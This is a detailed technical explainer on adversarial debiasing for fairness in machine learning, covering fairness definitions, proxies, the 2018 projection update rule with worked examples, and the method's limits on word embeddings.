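# Adversarial debiasing: removing a protected attribute without changing the data or the model, and where the method fails

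## What problem is the method meant to solve?

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its output reveals as little as possible about a personal characteristic such as sex or race. It uses two models, trained together. The predictor does the main task, such as estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan. The adversary is trained to infer the characteristic from the predictor's output, and the predictor is adjusted to make that inference fail. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) set out the method in general form and tried it on word analogies and census data. Other researchers had used adversaries for fairness a year or two earlier, but with narrower aims.

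The protected attribute, written Z, is a characteristic that a model's output should not depend on. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes IBM's toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, gives race, gender, caste and religion as examples and points out that which characteristics are protected depends on the application. X is the input, Y is the true answer (the label) and Ŷ is the prediction.

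### How a model picks up group differences

A model has adjustable numbers called weights, W, and a loss function L measures how far its predictions on the training examples are from the true labels. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_W L$, is the direction of change in the weights that raises L fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$, where η sets the step size, and repeats this many thousands of times.

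An ordinary loss contains no term for the protected attribute Z, such as sex. If sex, or anything correlated with it, helps to predict the labels, using it lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves the weights towards doing so.

The Adult dataset, a standard test case in this field, shows the effect. It describes about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census by 14 variables, and the usual task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn that much. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) trained four kinds of model on these data, from logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) to a small neural network. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.36 in the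 data, and it was lower still in all four models' predictions, because the models tended to miss high earners and missed a larger share of them among women. Training on equal numbers of men and women barely helped.

Some labels are less trustworthy than income, which is at least a fact about a person. Arrests partly reflect where the police patrol, and diagnoses partly reflect who gets to see a doctor. To measure the effect of faulty labels, Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult training data as low earners. They trained a logistic regression on these labels and tested it on unaltered data. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and high-earning women that the model correctly classified grew from 8 to 21 percentage points.

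### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the column that records Z, the obvious remedy, may not reduce the disparity. When Besse and colleagues deleted the sex column from Adult, both the disparity and the accuracy stayed almost the same.

Other columns can also reveal the protected attribute. An input that does this is called a proxy. In the Adult dataset, the "relationship" column is a proxy for sex because it contains the entries "Husband" and "Wife". *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) confirmed this with a statistical test for proxies. Columns that are only weak clues individually can also reveal the attribute in combination. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from all the remaining columns and reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it ranks a random man and a random woman in the right order 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

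Deleting the proxies too can reduce accuracy, because a proxy is often a good predictor. Occupation, for example, is correlated with sex but also strongly related to income. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a legal analysis, draws on the law scholars Barocas and Selbst to argue that criteria relevant to a sound decision can also be reliable signs of group membership, so withholding them makes predictions less accurate. The size of the loss depends on the column. When Sharma removed educational attainment from a Californian income model, because its lowest levels pointed to one racial category, the model's AUC fell only from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss could be larger in a dataset with dozens of such columns, and proxies that work only in combination are hard to find by checking one column at a time.

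Deleting a protected attribute can also prevent a model from correcting for its influence on other inputs, as Zhang and colleagues illustrated with an artificial example. They set a protected attribute r to 0 or 1 at random and drew a hidden quantity centred on r. The model received r and u, a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity, and had to predict whether a separate noisy measurement of the same quantity was above zero. Plain logistic regression gave u and r weights of 0.7 each. Deleting r would still leave the predictions dependent on it through u, which is on average one unit higher when r is 1. Adversarial debiasing kept r as an input and produced weights of 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r. The prediction then depended only on u − r, which has the same distribution in both groups.

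### When there is no column to delete

Text and images have no column for the protected attribute that could be dropped. A neural network turns its input into a representation, a vector (an ordered list) of numbers, before it gives an answer, and the protected attribute can be spread across that whole vector. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect edema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays. Separate classifiers could then recover the patient's sex from the model's representations with an AUC of 0.98, though nobody had trained the model to detect sex.

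A word embedding is a vector that represents a single word, learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposes two procedures for learning embeddings. In one of them, a simple network predicts a missing word from the four words before it and the four after it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors.

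Differences between the vectors turn out to carry meaning as well, which makes it possible to solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to woman as he is to ?", one computes

$$v = \text{woman} - \text{man} + \text{he}$$

and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as v, leaving out the three words in the question. Suppose, with invented vectors of two numbers each, that *man* is (2, 1), *woman* is (2, 5) and *he* is (7, 1). The step from *man* to *woman* is (0, 4). Adding it to *he* gives (7, 5), and in a good embedding *she* lies close by.

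The same arithmetic also brings out stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a widely used embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News articles. Besides the analogy in their title, it completed "father is to doctor as mother is to ?" with *nurse*. They worried that a search engine using such vectors to judge relevance could, for a query about computer science, rank a student's web page higher if it had the name John than if it had the name Mary, even if the pages were otherwise identical. None of the 300 numbers is labelled "gender", so a researcher who wants to treat gender as a protected attribute must first estimate where it lies in the space, for example from differences between pairs such as *he* and *she*.

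### Three definitions of fairness

"Should not depend on Z" can mean several things, and the method must target one of them. Zhang and colleagues consider three.

Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For every prediction ŷ and every group z,

$$P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Z=z) = P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y}).$$

For loans, this means the same approval rate in every group.

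Equality of odds requires independence only among people who share the same true label. For every ŷ, z and y,

$$P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Z=z,\, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y).$$

With yes-or-no labels, this means that the true positive rate (the share of eventual repayers who get a loan) and the false positive rate (the share of eventual defaulters who get one) must each be equal across groups.

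Equality of opportunity keeps the same equation but demands it for one chosen label only, usually the favourable one:

$$P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Z=z,\, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=1).$$

People who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and the formula places no condition on those who would not repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the last two definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and called the stricter one "equalized odds".

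An invented lender with 100 applicants in each of two groups shows how they come apart.

| | Would repay | of whom approved | Would default | of whom approved | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 48 | 40 | 4 | 52 |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 24 |

The lender approves 80% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters in both groups, so equality of odds holds, and so does equality of opportunity. Demographic parity fails because the lender approves 52% of group A and 24% of group B. If the lender approved 36 of group B's defaulters instead of 8, both groups would have an approval rate of 52%, which satisfies demographic parity. Equality of opportunity would still hold because the repayers' approval rates would not change, but equality of odds would fail because the false positive rate would be 10% in group A and 45% in group B.

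The conflict arises because the groups differ in base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, here 60% and 20%. When equality of odds holds, the gap in approval rates equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, times the difference in base rates: (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.28. This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which makes its predictions useless. Parikh and colleagues observed the conflict on the Adult dataset after artificially widening the difference in base rates. When they used a technique other than an adversary to give the model's representations nearly the same distribution in both groups, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equality of odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

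So someone has to choose between demographic parity and equality of odds. Hardt and colleagues made two objections to demographic parity. It allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval rates match, which is what the altered lender above does. It also rules out a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y) whenever base rates differ, while equality of odds always permits one. That is an advantage only if the labels are reliable. If Y records arrests rather than crimes, a predictor can satisfy equality of odds perfectly and still reproduce any bias in the arrests. Demographic parity does not use Y, which is a good reason to prefer it when the labels are suspect.

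### Where one can intervene

Researchers group the remedies by the stage at which they act. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications. Of these, 123 describe methods that change the data, 212 describe methods that change the training and 56 describe methods that change the outputs, with some publications counted more than once.

Changing the data means reweighting or relabelling some training examples, or transforming the columns. Any model can then train on the result. Changing the outputs leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues do this with a separate cut-off score for each group, which avoids retraining but requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Adjusting cut-offs can also add errors. When Besse and colleagues lowered the cut-off for women in the Adult dataset until the ratio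 of the two groups' rates of high-earner predictions came near 0.8, the number of women wrongly predicted to be high earners rose sharply.

Adversarial debiasing acts during training, and *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses it as the example of that class of methods. These methods train the model for accuracy and fairness at the same time, which typically gives the best trade-off between them, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Sharma still lists adversarial debiasing among the ways to search for a less discriminatory version of a credit model.

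One of the two claims that set adversarial debiasing apart from its rivals is that the data need no modification. Zhang and colleagues say this most plainly about their word embeddings. They never alter the original vectors, and training produces a transformation that is applied to them. If the claim holds generally, an organisation can keep one unmodified dataset and debias each model it builds from it.

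The 2018 paper also claims that the method is model-agnostic. It applies "regardless of how simple or complex the predictor's model is", provided that the predictor is trained with gradients, as nearly all modern neural networks are. But the survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) warns that methods built to work with every model may have to give up some performance. The predictors in the 2018 experiments were also tiny: a logistic regression for the census data and a formula with a single learned vector for the analogies.

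## How does the adversary remove the attribute during training?

It is hard to measure directly whether a prediction depends on a protected attribute, especially when either can take many values. Training a second model, the adversary, to guess the attribute from the prediction gives an indirect measure. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, the prediction contains little or no information about the attribute. The adversary's gradient also shows how to change the predictor to make guessing harder.

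### Where the idea came from

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work on learning representations whose components are independent of one another. It became popular through generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. One network turns random noise into artificial images, and another estimates the probability that a given image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the first network to counterfeiters and the second to police. Ideally, the artificial images end up with the same distribution as the real ones, so the second network outputs ½ for every image.

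Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, applied a similar contest to a network's internal representation. Their goal was to train an image classifier on one kind of image, such as labelled synthetic pictures, and use it on another, such as unlabelled photographs. A "domain classifier" predicted from the representation which kind of image had produced it, while training altered the representation to make that prediction fail. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, extended the work to data such as product reviews, with labelled reviews for one type of product and unlabelled reviews for another.

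Edwards and Storkey replaced the domain with a protected attribute: sex in the Adult dataset and race in American hospital records. They aimed only at demographic parity. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) then showed, in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, that the examples used to train the adversary determine which definition of fairness the predictor approaches. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016) addresses a similar need in physics, using an adversary to make the distribution of a classifier's output almost independent of a nuisance parameter, an uncertain quantity that affects the data but is not itself of interest.

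Zhang and colleagues therefore took most of their 2018 method from earlier work. They mainly added a new update rule for the predictor and a single scheme that covers all three definitions of fairness, for both categorical and continuous variables.

### One training step

The predictor has weights W and a loss L_P for the main task. The adversary has weights U and a loss L_A for guessing Z. Each training step uses a small batch of examples for which X, Y and Z are all known.

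The step begins with a forward pass, in which the predictor computes ŷ from x and the adversary computes a guess ẑ from ŷ. Suppose the predictor gives a loan applicant a score of 0.8, and the adversary estimates from this score a 0.7 probability that the applicant is a man. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The adversary's loss, L_A, is therefore 0.36 if the applicant is a man and 1.20 if she is a woman. With equal numbers of men and women, an adversary that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and training is meant to raise L_A to that level.

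The adversary has to receive the score of 0.8 rather than the final decision to approve. A tiny change in the predictor's weights usually leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the decision would provide no gradient. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to a software library that implements the method, therefore tells users to build networks that output real-valued scores.

The adversary then takes an ordinary gradient descent step, $U \leftarrow U - \eta \nabla_U L_A$, which makes it slightly better at predicting Z from the current predictor's scores.

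The predictor's update uses the fact that L_A also depends on W, because the adversary's input is the predictor's output. By the chain rule, each example contributes

$$\nabla_W L_A = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \hat{y}}\, \nabla_W \hat{y}.$$

The first factor is how much the adversary's loss changes with the score, and the second is how much the score changes with the predictor's weights, W. Moving W along this gradient raises the adversary's loss, so the predictor's update combines a step in that direction with one that lowers its own loss, L_P.

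The adversary has to keep training alongside the predictor. Suppose it has learned to guess that people with high scores are men. The predictor could make those guesses wrong by giving women the higher scores, but the scores would still reveal sex just as well. An adversary that keeps training learns the reversed pattern, so the predictor can prevent accurate guesses in the long run only by producing scores that carry no information about sex. Training the adversary to perfection before every predictor update would be too slow, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated a few steps for the adversary with one step for the other network. Edwards and Storkey strictly alternated between the two. After training, the predictor is used without the adversary.

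### The 2018 update rule

Write g for $\nabla_W L_P$ and h for $\nabla_W L_A$. Zhang and colleagues update the predictor by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(g - \operatorname{proj}_h g - \alpha h), \qquad \operatorname{proj}_h g = \frac{g \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\, h.$$

The term g lowers the task loss. The term −αh raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly. If sex helps to predict income, a step that improves the income prediction may also make the scores reveal more about sex. To prevent this, the update subtracts the projection, which is the part of g that lies along h. The rest of g is at right angles to h, so a small step along it does not change L_A.

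A hypothetical predictor with two weights shows the difference. Let g = (5, 1), h = (1, 1), α = 1 and η = 0.01. Then g · h = 6 and h · h = 2, so the projection of g onto h is 3h = (3, 3). A small change ΔW in the weights changes L_P by about g · ΔW and L_A by about h · ΔW.

| Direction used | Value | Change in weights | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g (no debiasing) | (5, 1) | (−0.05, −0.01) | −0.26 | −0.06 |
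| g − αh (plain subtraction) | (4, 0) | (−0.04, 0) | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| g − proj (projection only) | (2, −2) | (−0.02, 0.02) | −0.08 | 0 |
| g − proj − αh (full rule) | (1, −3) | (−0.01, 0.03) | −0.02 | +0.02 |

Plain subtraction still lowers the adversary's loss, L_A, so the scores reveal more about the protected attribute despite the penalty. The full rule raises L_A. Projection alone would leave L_A unchanged in this calculation, but real gradients are noisy because they come from small random batches. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that without −αh the predictor would probably drift towards helping the adversary.

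Under the full rule, L_A rises by about ηα(h · h), whatever g is. The rule does not guarantee that the main task's loss, L_P, falls. With α = 2 in the same example, the direction becomes (0, −4) and L_P rises by 0.04.

Ganin and Lempitsky call plain subtraction "gradient reversal". They insert a layer between the representation and the domain classifier that leaves its input unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The layers before it therefore receive g − λh, and standard software can train the whole network in one backward pass. Computing the projection in the 2018 rule requires g and h separately.

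The two rules are more closely related than they look. The projection is a multiple of h, so the full rule equals gradient reversal with the coefficient

$$\lambda = \alpha + \frac{g \cdot h}{h \cdot h},$$

recalculated at every step. In the example this is 1 + 3 = 4, and g − 4h is indeed (1, −3). Gradient reversal with λ = 4 would have taken the same step, but the researcher would have had to know the number in advance, and it changes during training. The adjustment can also go the other way. If g · h is negative, improving the task already makes Z harder to guess, and the projection removes that benefit. With g = (−5, 1), plain subtraction raises L_A by 0.06 and the full rule by only 0.02.

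In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, Celis and Keswani (2019) compared the rules on versions of the Adult dataset whose income labels they had altered to correlate more and more strongly with sex. They trained a logistic regression on each version, and the rule with the projection always brought the two sexes' rates of positive predictions closer together than plain subtraction did. This supports the projection, although their adversary differed from the 2018 one. Their α also started at 0.1 and shrank, which gave plain subtraction little force, so a larger coefficient might have narrowed the difference.

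AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, departs slightly from the formula. It computes the projection separately for each layer's weights, which discards more of g than the formula requires. Like Zhang and colleagues, it then passes the result to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's movement separately. Adam's first step moves all weights by the same amount, so (−0.01, 0.03) would become (−0.01, 0.01), and L_A would stay the same instead of rising. The table's arithmetic is exact only for plain gradient descent with very small steps.

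### A case that can be solved by hand

The previous section's artificial example is simple enough that we can check what the rule should produce. The protected attribute is r, and the hidden quantity v follows N(r, 1), a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. The input u and the second measurement w each follow N(v, 1) independently, and the predictor has to guess the sign of w.

Consider the ordinary model first. It has two clues about v, namely r and u, and each differs from v by noise of variance 1. The best estimate is their average, (u + r)/2, with a remaining variance of ½. The measurement w adds its own variance of 1, which makes 3/2 in total. Hence

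$$P(w>0 \mid r,u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(u+r)/2}{\sqrt{3/2}}\right) \approx \Phi\big(0.41\,(u+r)\big),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Logistic regression uses the similar curve σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and σ(1.7t) differs from Φ(t) by less than 0.01 everywhere. Since 1.7 × 0.41 ≈ 0.7, the fitted model should be close to σ(0.7u + 0.7r), which is what Zhang and colleagues report.

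For demographic parity they add a second logistic model as the adversary, which guesses r from the prediction. Write the predictor as σ(au + br + c). Since u equals r plus noise of variance 2 (1 from v and 1 from the measurement), the expression in brackets equals

$$(a+b)\,r + c + a \times \text{noise}.$$

The attribute's only effect on this score is to shift it by a + b, so the adversary can use the score to predict the attribute unless b = −a. When b = −a, the score depends only on the noise, s = u − r, which follows N(0, 2) in both groups and is therefore independent of r.

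The values of a and c follow from the chance that w is above zero for a given s. Substituting u = s + r into the formula for the ordinary model and averaging over the two equally likely values of r gives

$$P(w>0 \mid s) \approx \tfrac12\,\Phi(0.41\,s) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\big(0.41\,(s+2)\big).$$

At s = 0 this probability is about 0.65, which equals σ(0.6), so c ≈ 0.6. At s = −1 the two halves balance and the probability is exactly 0.5, so the score −a + c must be zero and a ≈ 0.6. The result is σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6), which is again the model that Zhang and colleagues report.

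The same distributions give the share of each group that a model would classify as positive with a cut-off of 0.5:

| | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (w > 0) | 50% | 76% |
| Ordinary model with u and r | 50% | 92% |
| Ordinary model with u only | 61% | 84% |
| Debiased model with u and r | 76% | 76% |

The ordinary model widens the true gap of 26 percentage points to 42. Deleting r reduces it to 23, still far from parity. An adversary could not fix a model that uses only u, because without a weight on r, the condition a + b = 0 forces a to be zero and everyone gets the same prediction. In this example, then, the predictor needs access to the protected attribute, including when it makes decisions, although Zhang and colleagues say that such access is not strictly necessary. If two people have the same measurement u, the one with r = 1 gets the lower score.

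### Reading the output or a hidden layer

Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the predictor's output. Ganin and Lempitsky, Edwards and Storkey, Beutel and colleagues, and most later researchers attach it to a representation inside the network, in a hidden layer. The adversary's gradient then changes only the layers up to that point, while the layers after it train on the main task alone.

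A hidden-layer adversary sets a stricter requirement. If a representation is independent of Z, so is everything computed from it, including the final prediction, but a prediction can be independent of Z even when the representation is not. Suppose a network for the artificial example stored the pair (u − r, r) in a hidden layer and gave r zero weight in the last layer. Its output would satisfy demographic parity, but anyone with access to the hidden layer could read r exactly.

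The choice between an output adversary and a hidden-layer adversary matters when someone else reuses the representation. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, imagine an organisation that sells representations of its data to companies whose aims it does not know. They tested this case on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the protected attribute. To measure how much age information remained, they trained a new classifier to recover the age group from the finished representations. Always guessing the more common group would be right about 74% of the time. The classifier was right 78.7% of the time without debiasing, 78.7% with an output adversary and 76.1% with a hidden-layer adversary. The output adversary therefore removed nothing measurable from the representation,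 and the hidden-layer adversary removed somewhat more than half of the classifier's small advantage over guessing.

Madras and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on the representations to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions. For seven of the ten, the classifiers that used the hidden-layer adversary's representation had smaller gaps in error rates between the age groups than any of four alternatives, one of which used an output adversary.

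An output adversary may not be needed at all. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, the best possible adversary that sees only the output has an advantage exactly equal to the demographic parity gap. Training against it therefore amounts to adding that gap to the task loss as a penalty, which needs no second network. The adversary is more useful when Z or the prediction is continuous, because there is then no single gap to penalise.

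If an organisation deploys one predictor and keeps its internals private, only the output affects people, so a stricter requirement may reduce accuracy without any benefit. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own hidden-layer method.

### From demographic parity to equality of odds

An adversary that receives only the prediction Ŷ enforces demographic parity, because it can use any link between Ŷ and the protected attribute Z to predict Z. To target equality of odds, Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true label Y. The adversary can then learn how Y and Z are related. The predictor cannot change that relation, so it can only remove information about Z in Ŷ that is not already in Y.

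The invented lender from the previous section has 100 applicants in each group and approves 52 from group A and 24 from group B. An adversary given only the fact that someone was approved can put the probability of group A at 52/76, or 68%, instead of 50%. Training would reduce this advantage by pushing the approval rates together. Now suppose the adversary is also given the label, which is whether the applicant would repay. Group A has 60 repayers and group B has 20, so the probability that a repayer is from group A is 75%. Among approved repayers, the numbers are 48 and 16, so the probability is still 75%. For defaulters, it is one third with or without the approval. The lender's decisions give this adversary no information about group beyond what the label already gives, so training would not change them.

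To target equality of opportunity, the only change needed is to train the adversary solely on examples with Y = 1. It can then penalise only differences among people with that label. Beutel and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset with a hidden-layer adversary. Training it on high earners did most to equalise the rates at which the model correctly classified high-earning men and women, and training it on low earners did most to equalise those rates for low earners. Using equal numbers of men and women to train the adversary improved fairness more than using the dataset's own proportions and made results more consistent across repeated runs, but it also reduced accuracy more.

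These choices can be hidden in software. The adversary in AIF360 always receives the true label, so the code targets equality of odds. A user who wants demographic parity would have to change the code. Fairlearn supports both criteria. Both libraries need the label only during training, because the predictor makes its decisions without the adversary.

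## What did the word-embedding experiment show?

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to complete analogies while an adversary tried to infer how male or female the right answer was. Debiasing changed the completions of "he is to she as doctor is to ?" from words like *nanny* and *maid* to words like *obstetrician* and *surgeon*. This result is encouraging, but the paper lists completions for only this analogy and reports no overall score. Later tests on other embeddings suggest that gender is harder to remove than this example implies.

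### Finding a gender direction

To give the adversary a value to guess, Zhang and colleagues used Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to estimate a gender direction, g, from the embedding itself.

A single pair such as *he* and *she* is an unreliable guide to gender because words have several uses. *Man* can be an exclamation or a verb, and one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They took the difference between the vectors in each pair and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, whereas ten random vectors would have spread it much more evenly. That direction, scaled to length 1, is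 g. The gender component of a word vector u is the number $g^\top u$.

To check that such pairs match people's idea of gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for words gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words gendered by stereotype, such as *sewing*. They then classified each word by whether its vector was closer to *she* or to *he*. The classifications agreed with the workers for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The direction therefore captures both kinds of association and cannot separate them.

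Bolukbasi and colleagues handled this with word lists. Their "hard debiasing" subtracts the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral and leaves words such as *queen* alone. It also adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that every neutral word is equally far from both words in the pair. Zhang and colleagues objected that this takes a lot of human input, whereas their method needs only the ten pairs.

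### The predictor and the adversary

The 2018 experiment used word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the Google analogy set, which Mikolov and colleagues had compiled. Each question supplies three word vectors, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the vector y of the right answer. The predictor computes

$$v = x_2 + x_3 - x_1, \qquad \hat{y} = v - w\,w^\top v,$$

and the completion is the word that best matches ŷ. The vector v is the usual analogy arithmetic, and w is the only thing the predictor learns. If w is zero, the output is simply v. If w has length 1, the formula removes the part of v that lies along w and keeps the rest.

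The protected attribute is $z = g^\top y$, the gender component of the right answer, which is a continuous number. The adversary predicts $z$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in the output, $\hat{z} = w_2^\top \hat{y}$. The adversary does not receive $y$, so the fairness target is demographic parity.

The learned transform leaves the stored word vectors unchanged, so anyone who uses them without it gets all the original associations. The transform also treats every question the same way, with no list of exempt words, so it may worsen answers that should be gendered, such as the answer to "brother is to sister as grandson is to ?".

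Only one of the fourteen question types in the Google set concerns male and female pairs, and those are mostly family terms. The others cover topics such as capitals, currencies, plurals and verb tenses, and none concerns occupations. The adversary therefore learned mainly from answers such as *Athens*, even though the test the paper reports is about a doctor.

### What training changed

Zhang and colleagues expected w to be zero or an unimportant direction without an adversary, and to move close to g or −g with one. The angles in this table follow from the two numbers they report for each case.

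| | $w^\top g$ | Length of w | Angle between w and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without debiasing | 0.08 | 0.82 | 84° |
| With debiasing | 0.55 | 0.96 | 55° |

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so 55° is a clear sign that the adversary pulled w towards gender. It is still a long way from parallel. If v lies exactly along g and has length 1, the amount left along g after the transform is

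$$g^\top(g - w\,w^\top g) = 1 - (w^\top g)^2 = 1 - 0.55^2 \approx 0.70.$$

The debiased model therefore keeps about 70% of such a vector's gender component, compared with 99% for the model without debiasing. Setting w = g would remove the component entirely. By Pythagoras, the learned w has a length of 0.55 along g and a larger length, 0.79, at right angles to it.

The completions of "he is to she as doctor is to ?" nevertheless changed a great deal:

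| Rank | Without debiasing | Score | With debiasing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | 1.01 | nurse | 0.71 |
| 2 | nanny | 0.90 | obstetrician | 0.69 |
| 3 | fiancée | 0.87 | pediatrician | 0.64 |
| 4 | maid | 0.87 | dentist | 0.64 |
| 5 | fiancé | 0.86 | surgeon | 0.63 |
| 6 | mother | 0.86 | physician | 0.63 |
| 7 | fiance | 0.86 | cardiologist | 0.61 |
| 8 | dentist | 0.86 | pharmacist | 0.61 |
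| 9 | woman | 0.86 | hospital | 0.60 |

Zhang and colleagues call the scores similarities, but one of them is above 1, so they cannot be cosines. They may be dot products with an unnormalized analogy vector. In that case, all the scores would fall whenever the transform shortened the vector, even if the match were just as good. The drop for *nurse* from 1.01 to 0.71 is therefore weak evidence, and the order of the words is more reliable. Only *nurse* and *dentist* were related to medicine before debiasing, but all nine words were afterwards.

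*Nurse* stayed in first place. Zhang and colleagues explain that it is the nearest neighbour of *doctor* in this embedding and that no amount of debiasing will change this. This explanation is reasonable, because if the model ignored gender completely, the step from *he* to *she* would have no effect and the task would be to find the word closest to *doctor*. The debiased list looks much like a list of *doctor*'s nearest neighbours, although the two words just below *nurse* are the specialties concerned with childbirth and children.

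They also report that the debiased model still completes "man is to woman as he is to ?" with *she*. This test is easy to pass because the search evidently skips the words in the question, since neither list above contains *doctor* itself. With *he* excluded, *she* could rank first even if the model could not tell the two apart.

In the paper's abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting embeddings as "still quite useful" for completing analogies. They do not report what share of the Google questions the model answered correctly, with or without the adversary. They also did not try the transformed vectors in any other application, such as classifying documents, which they list as a question for future work.

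### Which direction fools a linear adversary?

There may be a good reason why training did not move w all the way to g. Zhang and colleagues do not derive the ideal w, but it follows from their formulas.

The adversary is linear, meaning that it can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in ŷ. Suppose we judge it by its squared error and let it add a constant. It can then beat a constant guess whenever any number in ŷ is correlated with z. To defeat every adversary of this kind, the covariance between ŷ and z must be zero. Let c be the vector of covariances between each number in v and z. Then

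$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}, z) = c - w\,(w^\top c).$$

This is zero only if $c = w\,(w^\top c)$, so w must be parallel to c. Writing w as s times the unit vector along c turns the condition into $(1 - s^2)\,c = 0$, so w must also have length 1, unless c is zero and there is nothing to remove. (The 2018 adversary has no constant term. For it, the average of v times z takes the place of the covariance, and the two are equal if either v or z averages zero.)

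The vector c need not point along g. For example, suppose each word has two numbers, where the first is the gender component, so that g = (1, 0), and the second measures association with housework. If v always equals the right answer, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, then c = (1, 0.5).

- Removing g deletes the first number. The second is still correlated with z, so the adversary can use it to guess gender.
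- Removing the direction of c leaves only the combination "twice the second number minus the first". Its covariance with z is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so a linear adversary learns nothing.

Only the second option works, even though it keeps 20% of a vector that lies along g. In general, when v equals the right answer, c is parallel to g only if the gender component is uncorrelated with every component perpendicular to it. That is unlikely in an embedding that associates women with certain jobs and interests.

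An angle of 55° could therefore be exactly right. It could also be a compromise between fooling the adversary and solving the analogies, or a sign that training stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues don't report c or the adversary's final loss, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, when the adversary is a linear regression, the best single direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the target. LEACE, a later method that needs no adversary, also starts from this covariance.

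They also ran an experiment on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After they removed one direction, found by training a projection against a linear adversary, the accuracy fell to almost 50%, the level of guessing. Removing up to ten directions found with Bolukbasi and colleagues' technique made no significant difference. This is good evidence that a direction estimated from word pairs can be the wrong one to remove. But removing the adversarial direction protected only against linear classifiers. Two non-linear classifiers still identified the gender association with more than 90% accuracy.

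### Hidden bias after debiasing

Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that methods built around a gender direction mostly hide bias. After debiasing, *nurse* may be no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

Removing g from two word vectors a and b lowers their dot product by $(g^\top a)(g^\top b)$. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the gender components of 327 occupations had an average size of 0.08. For two occupations with components of that size, the similarity changes by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Words that were neighbours before debiasing therefore tend to remain neighbours.

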